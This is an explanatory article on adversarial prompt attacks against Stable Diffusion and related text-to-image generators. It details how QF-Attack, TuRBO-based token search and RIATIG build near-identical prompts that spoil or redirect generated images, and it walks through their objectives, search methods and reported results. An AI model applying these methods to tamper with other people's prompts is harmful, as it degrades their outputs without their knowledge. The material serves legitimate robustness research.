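# Adversarial prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion and how they compare with attacks on text-to-video models

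## How Stable Diffusion reads a prompt, and what counts as an attack

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate images from a written description, called the prompt. The first versions appeared in 2022 and build on the latent diffusion method described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Anyone can download the weights, which largely explains why most research on attacking image generators targets Stable Diffusion.

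An adversarial prompt is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the generated image or video departs from what the original prompt asked for. Given an altered version of "A black bicycle against a brick wall", the model may omit, replace or distort the bicycle, although a person would still read the prompt as the same request with a typing error or a few stray characters. Someone other than the user may make the change. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on video generators, points out that prompts often pass through third-party tools such as autocomplete plugins. The attacks differ mainly in which part of the generator they exploit.

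### From prompt to picture

A tokeniser first cuts the bicycle prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 words and word fragments. It also puts everything into lower case, so changing only the capitals has no effect. Common words usually have their own entry, and this prompt comes to about seven tokens plus a start marker and an end marker. *CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing one character to make "bic)cle". The vocabulary has no such word, so the tokeniser splits it into shorter pieces, and the one-character edit replaces the token for "bicycle" with several others.

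The text encoder then turns the tokens into vectors. Early Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Each token starts with a vector from a lookup table, and a stack of layers then mixes information between positions. Padding fills the unused positions, so the result is always 77 vectors of 768 numbers each.

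In this mixing, each position takes in information from earlier positions but not from later ones, so characters added at the end of the prompt leave the vectors for "black" and "bicycle" unchanged. They can change only the vectors at their own positions, the end marker and the padding, yet many attacks only add a suffix.

They can work because the image side of the model draws on all 77 vectors. Generation starts from random noise in a compressed form of the picture, the latent, which for a 512 × 512 image is a grid of 64 × 64 locations with four numbers at each. A denoising network removes the noise step by step, and at every step it consults the text through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues define as

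$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here Q holds a vector for each location in the half-finished picture, K and V hold vectors for each of the 77 text positions, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The product QKᵀ measures how well each location matches each text position. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and each location receives the weighted average of the V vectors. A suffix can therefore change this average without changing the vector for "bicycle".

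Stable Diffusion amplifies the prompt's influence at each denoising step. The network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the difference is multiplied by a number called the guidance scale. *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 steps and a scale of 7.5, so any change that an edit to the prompt makes to the estimate is also multiplied by 7.5. At those settings, one picture takes about 100 passes through the denoising network. A decoder then converts the finished latent into an image in a single pass.

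The random seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different seed produces a different bicycle, perhaps from another angle, and occasionally a poor one. A fair before-and-after comparison therefore uses the same seed for both images, and measurements should be averaged over several seeds.

### Cosine similarity and the CLIP score

Most of these attacks rely on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

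$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The embedding displacement of an edit is one minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's vector before the edit, a, and its vector afterwards, b. If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the product a · b is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96 and the displacement is 0.04. If b is (−4, 3) instead, the vectors are at a right angle, so the similarity is 0 and the displacement is 1. If b is (6, 8), the similarity is 1 and the displacement is 0, even though b is twice as long as a, because the similarity depends only on direction.

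The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image–caption pairs in batches of 32,768, raising the similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of the false pairings in each batch. To judge an attack, researchers compare the generated image with the original prompt, not the edited one.

A good match between an image and a prompt can have a CLIP score well below 1, because CLIP's training only rewards a true pair for scoring higher than false ones. For unattacked images from Stable Diffusion v1.4, *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023) reports an average of 0.277, and Xia and colleagues report 0.279 for short prompts and 0.318 for long ones. Yang and colleagues got 0.200 when they scored pictures of one object against a caption naming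 another, such as a picture of a car against "a photo of dog". The studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but most of the useful range is between about 0.2 and 0.3, which makes a drop of 0.05 large.

The score doesn't show whether an image is missing a bicycle or a wall, so Yang and colleagues also ran an object detector on the images. An attack tuned to one CLIP model might do unusually well or badly when that same model computes the score. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) avoids this by scoring the images with a CLIP model that the attacked generators don't use.

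### The attack as an optimisation problem

Li and colleagues state the problem in a form that suits images as well as video:

$$\max_{X'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(X)),\,f(G(X'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(X,X')\ge\epsilon$$

X is the original prompt, X′ is the edited prompt, and G is the generator. f scores an output, and the loss is the drop in that score, f(G(X)) − f(G(X′)). If f is the CLIP score, an edit that lowers the bicycle picture's score from 0.28 to 0.20 has a loss of 0.08. g measures how similar the two prompts are, and ε is the minimum similarity allowed.

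Without the constraint, the problem would be trivial. An attacker could replace the whole prompt with "a horse in a field", and the score against the original prompt would drop sharply even though the generator had worked correctly.

This is an untargeted attack, which only has to spoil the match between the picture and the prompt. A targeted attack has to remove or produce a chosen object. Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, require that an image classifier assign the picture to the chosen category, and that the edited prompt stay similar to the original and contain no word related to the category. Without the ban on related words, an attacker who wanted a zebra could just ask for one.

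Computing f(G(X′)) means generating a picture for every candidate prompt. QF-Attack, the query-free attack of Zhuang and colleagues, avoids that by replacing the objective with

$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\big(\tau_\theta(x),\,\tau_\theta(x')\big)$$

where τ_θ is the text encoder. Minimising the similarity maximises the embedding displacement, and the attacker hopes that the picture will follow the vector. (The survey by Truong, Dang and Le (2024), *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describes this objective in words as minimising the difference between the embeddings. Its formula has it the right way round.)

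The encoder's output comes in two forms, which the notation doesn't distinguish. According to *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023), Stable Diffusion uses the whole sequence of vectors, including padding, while CLIP compares texts with images using only the end marker's vector, after a further linear projection. An edit could move one of these further than the other, so a reported displacement means little without knowing which was measured.

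### How close is close?

The simplest measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. "Bic)cle" is at distance 1 from "Bicycle". *Robustness in Both Domains* caps this distance at k and looks for the most damaging prompt within the cap. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The bicycle prompt has 36 characters, so one substitution gives a similarity of 0.97, and adding a space and five stray characters at the end gives 0.86.

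The number of characters changed in a prompt doesn't show how much its meaning has changed. Replacing "wall" with "ball" takes one edit and describes a different picture, while replacing "bicycle" with "bike" takes four and describes the same one. Counted by words, each replacement is a single change.

Li and colleagues measure similarity in meaning with SentenceTransformer, a language model that turns each whole prompt into a vector, and take the cosine similarity of the two vectors. They need a model separate from the attacked text encoder because an encoder-based attack would otherwise have to move the vector far away and keep it nearby at the same time. The use of different models also means that similarly named scores in this field's results tables have to be read differently. "Text similarity" in Xia and colleagues' paper comes from CLIP, and a low value means that the attack succeeded,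 whereas "semantic similarity" in Li and colleagues' paper comes from SentenceTransformer, and a high value means that the edit is discreet.

Papers also sort edits by size into character-level, word-level and sentence-level, the last usually meaning a rewritten prompt. They don't always agree on the boundaries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), classifies a suffix of five random characters as a word-level edit because it adds a word, while Li and colleagues call the same edit character-level.

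None of these measures shows whether a person would notice the change. Five characters of gibberish are a small change by character count, but they are obvious to anyone who looks at the prompt. The same survey names this visibility as a main weakness of existing attacks.

### What the attacker can reach

The other big difference between attacks is how much access the attacker has to the model. In the table, as in Li and colleagues' definition, a query is one complete run of the generator that produces an image or a video.

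| Access | What the attacker has | What guides the search | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model (white-box) | All weights and gradients | Gradients from the picture back to the prompt | Heavy computation at each step; impossible against a closed service |
| Text encoder only (encoder-only access) | The text encoder's weights, but no way to run or inspect the image generator | Embedding displacement, with or without gradients | One pass through a small network per candidate and no queries, but the picture may not follow the vector |
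| Outputs with scores | The ability to run the generator, plus a numerical score for each output | The scores | At least one query per candidate, in computing time or fees |
| Outputs alone | The ability to run the generator, plus a yes-or-no verdict, such as "bicycle" or "no bicycle" | The verdicts | The same price per query, and usually more queries, since each gives less information |

Running the text encoder takes far less computation than running the whole generator. In Stable Diffusion v1, the encoder has 123 million parameters and runs once per candidate prompt, while the denoising network has 860 million and runs about a hundred times per picture. According to Zhuang and colleagues, one earlier query-based attack needs 10,000 queries to find a single adversarial prompt. At 50 steps with guidance, that would mean a million passes through the denoising network. Some query-based attacks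 need far fewer queries, such as T2VAttack, a score-based attack on video generators that needs a few dozen.

Encoder-only access arises because developers of image generators tend to use a public CLIP model unchanged rather than pay to train their own. The developers' model card for Stable Diffusion, CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, lists the text encoder as fixed and pretrained. An attacker can download that encoder without using Stable Diffusion. The attacker must pick the right encoder, since Stable Diffusion 2 uses a different CLIP model and the later SDXL uses two text encoders together. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can still craft a prompt on one model and try it on another, hoping it transfers.

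The distinction between score-based and decision-based attacks comes from research on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. A score-based attack uses the probabilities that the classifier returns, while a decision-based attack has only the final label. *I See Dead People* (2023), a paper on attacking image-captioning models, lists both as kinds of black-box attack. An image generator returns a picture but no probabilities, so the attacker has to compute a score, typically by running CLIP on the picture. Whether an attack on a generator is score-based therefore depends more on the attacker's tools than on what the service returns.

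### Two confusions of naming

The score in a score-based attack is a single number that rates a finished output, so such an attack can target any generator, including one that doesn't use diffusion. In research on diffusion models, "score" already meant the gradient of the log-likelihood, ∇ₓ log p(x), which is a vector with one entry for each number in the image. It points from a noisy image towards more probable ones, and "score-based" models generate pictures by following it.

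The labels for access are even less consistent, and QF-Attack has been given most of them. Zhuang and colleagues call it query-free because it never runs the diffusion process. Yang and colleagues assume the same access for their own attack and call it grey-box. Xia and colleagues list QF-Attack's greedy and genetic versions as "query-based black-box attacks", and call their own method black-box too, though it also uses CLIP's text encoder. Both 2024 surveys classify QF-Attack as white-box.

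Each label can be defended. The attacker knows everything about the text encoder (white-box), nothing about the rest (black-box), and so has partial knowledge overall (grey-box). "Query-based" fits only if a pass through the text encoder counts as a query, but the term then covers both attacks that need almost no computation and attacks that need thousands of generated images. "Grey-box" is also ambiguous, because *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), another survey, uses it for an attacker who extracts the denoising network's intermediate output at each step, which is a different kind of access. "Encoder-only access" is clearer because it states which part of the model the attacker has.

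### Searching for the prompt

Whatever the objective, an attacker has to find an edit that achieves it, and there are too many possible edits to try them all. A standard keyboard has 69 distinct characters, ignoring case and counting the space, which gives about 1.6 billion five-character suffixes. Four tokens from CLIP's full vocabulary give about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ combinations. Three methods of searching for the edit are common.

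Projected gradient descent, or PGD, comes from attacks on images, where pixel values can change by tiny amounts. Each step follows the gradient of the objective and then projects the result back into the permitted range. Tokens can't change by tiny amounts, so attackers optimize continuous values instead. In one version, every candidate token gets a weight, and the encoder receives the weighted mixture. The gradient shows which weights to raise, and the projection keeps the weights non-negative and summing to one. At the end, the attacker picks actual tokens according to the weights, which can lose part of the gain. Yang and colleagues instead adjust vectors that need not match any token, but replace each with the nearest real token's vector whenever they evaluate the prompt.

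Greedy search needs no gradients. It might try all 69 characters in the first position, keep the best, and then do the same for each later position. For five positions, that takes 345 evaluations instead of the 1.6 billion needed to try every combination. But greedy search never revisits a position, so it will miss two characters that do damage only in combination, since neither looks promising alone.

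A genetic algorithm maintains a population of candidate prompts. In each round it scores them, keeps the best and produces new ones by random mutation and often by crossover, which splices two candidates together. Xia and colleagues drop crossover because it garbles the text, and they fix the number of altered characters at three. Each mutation either replaces an altered character with a different one or restores it and alters a character elsewhere. This explores combinations that a greedy search would miss, but it needs more evaluations and some luck.

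PGD needs gradients from the full model or the text encoder. Greedy and genetic search need only a score for each candidate prompt. The score can be how far the prompt's embedding moves from the original, which requires one pass through the text encoder, or the CLIP score of a newly generated image, which requires a full query to the model.

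## The 2023 query-free attack on Stable Diffusion

QF-Attack, which Zhuang and colleagues presented at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, adds five characters to the end of a prompt. The attacker uses only the text encoder to find the characters that move the prompt's vector furthest, and generates no images during the search. The paper contrasts this with a query-based attack that takes 10,000 queries.

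The attack has an untargeted version and a targeted one, which tries to remove one thing from the image and leave the rest unchanged. The paper's abstract mistakenly links its "steerable key dimensions" to the untargeted version, but only the targeted attack uses them. Zhuang and colleagues argue that the weakness of text-to-image models is rooted in the text encoder, because a string that a human reader would skip over can change the encoder's output a lot. If they are right, a better denoising network wouldn't help much as long as it received the same vectors.

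### Five characters and one objective

The untargeted objective is still to minimize cos(τ_θ(x), τ_θ(x′)), but x′ is now the original prompt x followed by five added characters. A person can still read the whole original request, followed by some gibberish.

This objective leaves out everything downstream of the encoder, namely the denoising network, the guidance scale and the random seed. The attacker therefore doesn't have to repeat the search for each seed, and can try the same string on any other generator that uses the same encoder. But the search doesn't check the picture either, so two strings that move the vector equally far score equally well, even if one makes the bicycle vanish and the other only changes the colour of the bricks.

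CLIP's text encoder takes at most 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker, and Stable Diffusion's usual pipeline cuts off the rest. If a prompt already fills the other 75 positions, a string appended to it never reaches the encoder.

### Three ways to choose the characters

Zhuang and colleagues try three optimisers on this objective: projected gradient descent (PGD), greedy search and a genetic algorithm.

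Their PGD follows *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which developed the method for attacking text classifiers. The method treats the weights on the candidate tokens as probabilities. In every round, it draws tokens with those probabilities, runs the model on the resulting text and computes the gradient of the objective. It averages the gradients over several draws because a single draw is noisy. Hou and colleagues found that 20 draws were enough. Since the model always receives real tokens rather than a blend of them, the objective that the attacker optimises stays close to the objective measured on the final text.

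Suppose, for example, that one position has three candidates with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the averaged gradient is (−2, 0, 1). A negative entry means that raising that candidate's probability would lower the cosine similarity. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.1. The projection then finds the nearest valid set of probabilities, here by subtracting a third of the excess from each, which gives about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. The next draws will therefore include the first candidate more often.

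Hou and colleagues' method also selects which positions to change and penalises text that a language model scores as unnatural. Neither feature is much use in the query-free attack, which always adds its characters at the end of the prompt and doesn't try to make them readable. Zhuang and colleagues run PGD for 100 steps with a base learning rate of 0.1.

The paper gives no settings for greedy search. Choosing characters one at a time is risky because the tokeniser can merge two neighbouring letters into one token, so a character that did well on its own may disappear into a different token once the next one is added.

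The genetic algorithm scores whole strings, so it accounts for such mergers. Zhuang and colleagues run it for 50 generations with 20 candidates in each and a mutation rate of 0.3. That comes to about 1,000 strings, less than a millionth of the 1.6 billion that a standard keyboard allows.

The whole search also takes very little computation, roughly as much as generating one picture. Estimated crudely as parameters times passes, a thousand runs of the text encoder take about one and a half times as much work as generating a single picture with guidance. The true ratio is probably lower, because the denoising network processes thousands of image locations at each pass, while the encoder processes only 77 text positions.

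### Removing one object

For the targeted attack, the attacker first has to find out which parts of the vector carry the object. Zhuang and colleagues do this with pairs of sentences that differ in whether they mention it. To remove the bicycle from "A black bicycle against a brick wall", for example, an attacker could pair "a dog and a bicycle" with "a dog", "a tree and a bicycle" with "a tree", and so on. Call the sentence with the object s_i and the one without it s′_i. Each pair gives a difference vector:

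$$d_i=\tau_\theta(s_i)-\tau_\theta(s'_i)$$

One pair isn't enough, because the difference also depends on the dog. Across many pairs, though, the effects of dogs and trees should point in different directions, while the effect of the bicycle should keep recurring. The attacker therefore looks at each coordinate j of the vectors and asks whether adding the object pushes it the same way every time:

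$$I_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\left|\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sign}(d_{i,j})\right|>\epsilon n\\[4pt]0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The sign is +1 if the coordinate went up and −1 if it went down. Coordinates with I_j = 1 are the steerable key dimensions. Zhuang and colleagues use n = 10 pairs and a threshold ε of 0.9, so the sum must exceed 9 in absolute value. The table shows this calculation for four made-up coordinates.

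| Coordinate | Went up | Went down | Sum of signs | Key dimension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 0 | 10 | −10 | Yes |
| C | 9 | 1 | 8 | No |
| D | 6 | 4 | 2 | No |

With a threshold of 0.9, all ten pairs must in practice agree in sign. A single pair with the opposite sign replaces a +1 with a −1, which lowers the sum from 10 to 8 and the average to 0.8. The sum can be 9 only if one of the differences is exactly zero.

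If the signs were coin tosses, all ten would agree with a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512, so the test excludes most chance agreement. It is less effective at excluding agreement caused by something else the pairs have in common.

In the bicycle example, the sentence that mentions the object is always longer and always contains "and". A coordinate that responds to length or to "and" would therefore pass the vote as easily as one that responds to bicycles. Pairing "a dog and a bicycle" with "a dog and a lamp" would remove that ambiguity.

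The vote also doesn't account for the size of each change. A coordinate that rises slightly in all ten pairs becomes a key dimension, but one that rises a lot in nine pairs and falls slightly in the tenth does not.

The attacker then minimises the same cosine similarity as before, but only over the key dimensions:

$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\big(\tau_\theta(x)\odot I,\ \tau_\theta(x')\odot I\big)$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying coordinate by coordinate, which sets everything outside the key dimensions to zero. Suppose the original vector is (3, 4, 1, 2) and the first two coordinates are the key ones. The attacker wants an edit that leads to a vector like (4, −3, 1, 2), which turns the key part by a right angle, so the masked similarity is 0, and leaves the other two coordinates unchanged.

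But an edit that leads to (4, −3, −1, −2) also has a masked similarity of 0, although it reverses the other two coordinates. The objective scores these edits equally because it directs the search towards the object's coordinates and has no term that protects the rest of the picture. An attacker who wanted that protection could add a term that rewards similarity outside the mask.

The mask also discards direction. The difference vectors show which way each coordinate moves when a bicycle is added to the sentence, so the attacker could use them to push the prompt the opposite way. The masked objective instead rewards any movement away from the original within those coordinates, so the attack may remove the bicycle or replace it with another object.

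### One vector or seventy-seven?

All these formulas treat τ_θ(x) as a single vector, but it could be either the summary vector from the end marker or the full sequence of 77 vectors that Stable Diffusion reads. Zhuang and colleagues mention that the embeddings go to the cross-attention layers, which suggests the full sequence, but they don't state which of the two they use to compute the cosine. The README of their official code, *QF-Attack*, doesn't make this clear either.

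The choice changes what the attack optimises. An attacker can get one cosine from the full sequence by joining the 77 vectors into one long vector. If all 77 have about the same length, the cosine of the long vectors is close to the average of the 77 separate cosines. The bicycle prompt and its start marker take up eight positions, which a suffix can't change, so each of those eight always has a cosine of 1. If the five added characters become four tokens, they and the end marker take up the next five positions. Padding fills the remaining 64, so it makes up 83% of the average.

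Suppose that an edit lowers the similarity to 0.3 at those five positions but only to 0.9 in the padding. The average over the full sequence is (8 + 5 × 0.3 + 64 × 0.9)/77, or about 0.87, a displacement of 0.13. If the summary vector's similarity also fell to 0.3, its displacement would be 0.7. An attacker using the summary vector would judge the edit very successful, even though most of the denoising network's input had hardly changed.

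In practice the gap is probably smaller. Early Stable Diffusion pads prompts by repeating the end marker, and the vector at each padding position is computed from the whole prompt, including the suffix. An edit that changes the summary vector will therefore tend to change the padding vectors too, though how closely the two are linked is an empirical question.

The choice between the summary vector and the full sequence matters more for the targeted attack. The summary vector has 768 coordinates, so random signs would produce one or two false key dimensions. The full sequence has 77 × 768 = 59,136 coordinates, and the same rate of 1 in 512 would produce about 115. Each coordinate in the full sequence also belongs to a particular position in the text. The fourth word of "a dog and a bicycle" is in a position where "a dog" has only padding, so part of the difference comes from comparing a word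 with padding. A suffix also can't change any key dimension in the first eight positions of the bicycle prompt, so those dimensions are useless to the attacker.

There is some evidence that the full-sequence version works. Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, lay the encoder's vectors end to end in the way just described. Their own attack tries to swap one object for another, with the score

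$$S(x')=w_t\cos\big(\mathcal{H}(\text{target}),\mathcal{H}(x')\big)-w_s\cos\big(\mathcal{H}(\text{original}),\mathcal{H}(x')\big)$$

where H is the long vector and the two weights set how much the attacker cares about approaching the target and leaving the original. With w_t set to zero, only the second term remains, and maximising it is the same as minimising QF-Attack's cosine. Shahgir and colleagues use this setting, with five tokens limited to ordinary keyboard characters, to emulate QF-Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They offer it as an illustration, so it shows that the full sequence is a workable choice without showing that Zhuang and colleagues made it.

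### What the experiment found

Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 20 prompts and generated 10 images for each, or 200 images per condition. A lower CLIP score indicates a stronger attack.

| Untargeted attack | Mean CLIP score | Drop from no attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.277 | |
| Random characters | 0.271 | 0.006 (2%) |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.022 (8%) |
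| PGD | 0.226 | 0.051 (18%) |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.074 (27%) |

The row for random characters is the most useful control. Adding random characters to the end of a prompt does almost no harm, so the encoder isn't sensitive to just any noise there. The damage comes from searching for effective characters, as the genetic algorithm causes a drop about twelve times as large as random characters do.

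Yang and colleagues measured a score of 0.200 for pictures of one object paired with a caption naming another. If every spoiled image scored 0.200 and every intact one 0.277, the greedy average would correspond to about 29% spoiled images, the PGD average to 66% and the genetic average to 96%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because real images don't fall into two groups and the two studies used different prompts. They suggest that the genetic attack usually ruins the picture and the greedy one usually doesn't.

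PGD came second, even though it was the only optimiser with access to gradients. Hou and colleagues had found gradients a clear help on text classifiers. On a set of film-review sentences, their method fooled the language model BERT in 93.5% of cases, against 87.8% for a greedy search over the same candidate words. PGD beat greedy search on Stable Diffusion too. But Hou and colleagues' candidates were plausible words, and gradients may be less useful for choosing among unrelated punctuation marks and letters, because the effect of a small change in probability is a poor guide to the effect of a whole new character.

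Shahgir and colleagues suggest another reason for the genetic algorithm's success. CLIP's text encoder is somewhat like a bag-of-words model, with little sensitivity to word order, so an attacker can benefit from changing several tokens at once. In their object-swapping experiments, changing several tokens per step succeeded in 26.4% of 1,000 attacks, compared with 24.4% when changing one at a time. That difference of 20 attacks could be due to chance, so the explanation is plausible but not well supported.

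In the targeted attack, the CLIP score fell from 0.229 to 0.186, a drop of 19%. The untargeted test started from a different score, 0.277, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable, and the smaller drop doesn't mean that the targeted attack is weaker.

The paper also includes a case study involving a bicycle and "WALL-E", a robot in an animated film. The score fell from 0.293 to 0.217 in this case, a drop of 0.076. The genetic algorithm's average drop was 0.074, so judging by the score, Zhuang and colleagues didn't pick an unusually dramatic example.

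### How far the evidence goes

Twenty prompts is a small sample, even with ten images generated for each. The extra images average out the effect of the random seed, but they don't show how well the attack would work on other prompts.

Some prompts are much easier to attack than others. Shahgir and colleagues ran ten attacks on each of 100 pairs of prompts. All ten failed to turn a swan swimming in a lake into a horse, but nine out of ten turned the horse into a swan. Success seems to depend largely on what the model would draw anyway. When they replaced the noun with padding, Stable Diffusion still had a default object for the scene. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average when the target object was closer to that default than the original object was, and 12% when it was further away. These attacks were on a later version, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and aimed for a specific object, which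 is harder than just spoiling the picture. Even so, if success can vary this much, the average over 20 prompts depends heavily on which 20 they are. Later studies retested QF-Attack on other prompts.

Another concern is that CLIP both guides the search and scores the result. The circularity is limited because the score compares the image with the original prompt, without the five added characters. A string that disrupted only the text encoding and left the picture intact would not lower the score. But this setup misses any damage that CLIP can't detect. If the encoder represents two scenes by nearly the same vector, the search gains almost nothing by moving from one to the other, and the score would barely change if it did.

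CLIP also classifies individual images with mediocre accuracy. Shahgir and colleagues asked three people to label 200 images from their own attacks as matching the original prompt, the target prompt or neither. CLIP matched the majority label 62% of the time, even with thresholds tuned for the best results. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, matched it 79% of the time. When the labels recorded only whether the attack had succeeded, CLIP matched 70% of the time and InstructBLIP 86%.

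An average score over 200 images is more reliable than a score for one, because random errors partly cancel out. The gap between 0.277 and 0.203 is therefore unlikely to be due to noise in the scoring. That is less certain for the gap between 0.277 and 0.255, and neither gap measures how many of the images a person would reject.

The targeted attack has the weakest support. Zhuang and colleagues write that it can remove the chosen content "without causing much change in untargeted image content", and they show example images, but they don't measure how well the other content survives. The claim needs that measurement because the masked objective doesn't protect the other content. For the bicycle prompt, one could score the images against "a brick wall" before and after the attack, or run an object detector on both sets. Repeating these measurements for the untargeted attack would show whether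 using the key dimensions makes the removal more selective, or whether five well-chosen characters disrupt the whole image, including the bicycle.

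## Attacks that work by querying the image generator

Unlike QF-Attack, a query-based attack generates images from each candidate prompt and scores them. Two targeted attacks of this kind appeared in 2023. *Adversarial Prompting for Black Box Foundation Models* (Maus, Chao and colleagues, 2023) searches for a few tokens that make Stable Diffusion draw a chosen object. RIATIG searches for an oddly worded sentence that reproduces a chosen picture.

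### Searching for tokens by Bayesian optimisation

In one example, Maus and colleagues put "pegasus yorkshire wwii taken" in front of "a picture of the ocean", and Stable Diffusion v1.5 produced images that a classifier labelled as aircraft. None of the four added tokens had that effect alone.

To find such a prefix, an attacker has to choose four tokens from a vocabulary of about 49,000. Maus and colleagues turn this into a continuous problem. They represent each token by a vector of 768 numbers, so a candidate prefix is a point with 4 × 768 = 3,072 coordinates, and the search can move anywhere in that space. The generator accepts only text, so before each test they replace each of the four vectors, e, with the nearest real token:

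$$\text{proj}_S(e)=\arg\min_{t\in S}\|g(t)-e\|_2$$

Here g(t) is the vector of token t, and S is the set of tokens the attacker may use. For example, with vectors of two numbers, a search might arrive at (0.9, 0.2) when the nearest tokens are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The distances are 0.22 and 1.20, so the prompt gets the token at (1, 0). All the points around a token lead to that token, so a small move often leaves the prompt unchanged.

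Stable Diffusion then generates five images from the prompt. ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, gives each image a probability p of belonging to the target class. The loss is the average of −log p over the five images. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the average loss is 0.77, and the last image accounts for 60% of it. The loss therefore favors prompts that produce the target reliably over prompts that produce it perfectly but only occasionally.

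Each test is slow, so the attack has to extract as much information as possible from each one. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the points already tested. The model predicts the loss at untested points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose it predicts 2.0 ± 0.1 at point A and 2.3 ± 1.0 at point B. B looks worse on average, but its loss could easily be as low as 1.3, so B may be the better point to test. The search adds the result to the model's data and repeats the cycle.

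Ordinary Bayesian optimisation spends too long exploring when there are thousands of coordinates. Maus and colleagues use a variant called TuRBO, which confines the search to a box around the best point so far. The sides of the box double after a run of improvements, up to a limit, and halve after a run of failures. If the box becomes too small, the search restarts.

TuRBO has been compared with Square Attack, a method from research on image classifiers. The version of Square Attack used in the comparison changes a random tenth of the coordinates at each step and keeps the change if the loss falls.

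### Which prompts and objects they tested

Maus and colleagues tried three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the prompt could be any four tokens. In the next, they banned every token that produced the target on its own, meaning that it gave the target class a probability above about 5%. In the hardest, the permitted tokens had to come before "a picture of a dog", "a picture of a mountain" or "a picture of the ocean" and override that phrase.

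The targets for the easiest task were 400 ordinary ImageNet classes with one-token names and 150 broader classes, such as "wolf", which covers the timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf and coyote. The harder tasks used 12 ordinary classes, including violin, church and goldfinch, and 20 broader ones, including aircraft, fruit and piano. The table shows how often the target was the most probable class in most of the five images.

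| Task | Target classes | TuRBO | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any four tokens | Ordinary | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| Any four tokens | Broader | 42.0% | 12.7% |
| Related tokens banned | Ordinary | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Related tokens banned | Broader | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Permitted tokens before an existing prompt | Ordinary | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Permitted tokens before an existing prompt | Broader | 37.3% | 0.0% |

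The ban on related tokens seems to make the task easier only because Maus and colleagues chose the 32 classes for the harder tasks from those on which the unrestricted search had already succeeded. One of the zeros for Square Attack must be a mistake. The paper reports that 10% of the broader classes met both this criterion and a second one when related tokens were banned, so the rate for this criterion alone can't be zero.

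The 18.5% is surprisingly low, given that the search could use the name of the target class. But the search starts from 100 random points, the name is one token among 49,000, and trying most other tokens does little to guide the search towards it. ResNet18 also has to distinguish between similar classes, which helps explain why the broader classes did better.

Square Attack's failure shows that methods for attacking classifiers may not work on prompts. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) still uses it as a highly efficient baseline, and attributes its success with few queries to a carefully optimised starting point. A search over tokens that starts at random lacks this advantage. Many of its small random steps probably also lead back to the same tokens, and so provide no new information.

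### RIATIG: a new wording for a chosen picture

RIATIG starts with a picture that the attacker wants and a sentence about something else. In the demo that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) supply with the code for *RIATIG*, the sentence is "a herd of cows that are grazing on the grass", and the picture shows a red and white boat on a lake. A genetic algorithm then rewrites the sentence until the generator draws something like the boat, while the wording stays different from the boat's caption. Liu and colleagues state the problem as

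$$\max_{x^*}\ \cos\big(E_i(G(x^*)),E_i(y_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\cos\big(E_t(x^*),E_t(x_t)\big)>\eta$$

where x* is the adversarial prompt, y_t is the target picture and x_t is its caption. E_i and E_t are CLIP's image and text encoders. The first expression is the fitness function, which compares two images. The constraint is an embedding displacement, but here it has a minimum instead of a maximum, since the new prompt has to be far from the caption.

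The algorithm begins with 300 mutated versions of the starting sentence. It generates an image from each one and keeps the 25 with the highest fitness. It then pairs these as parents and uses crossover and mutation to produce 50 new sentences for the next round, from which it again keeps 25.

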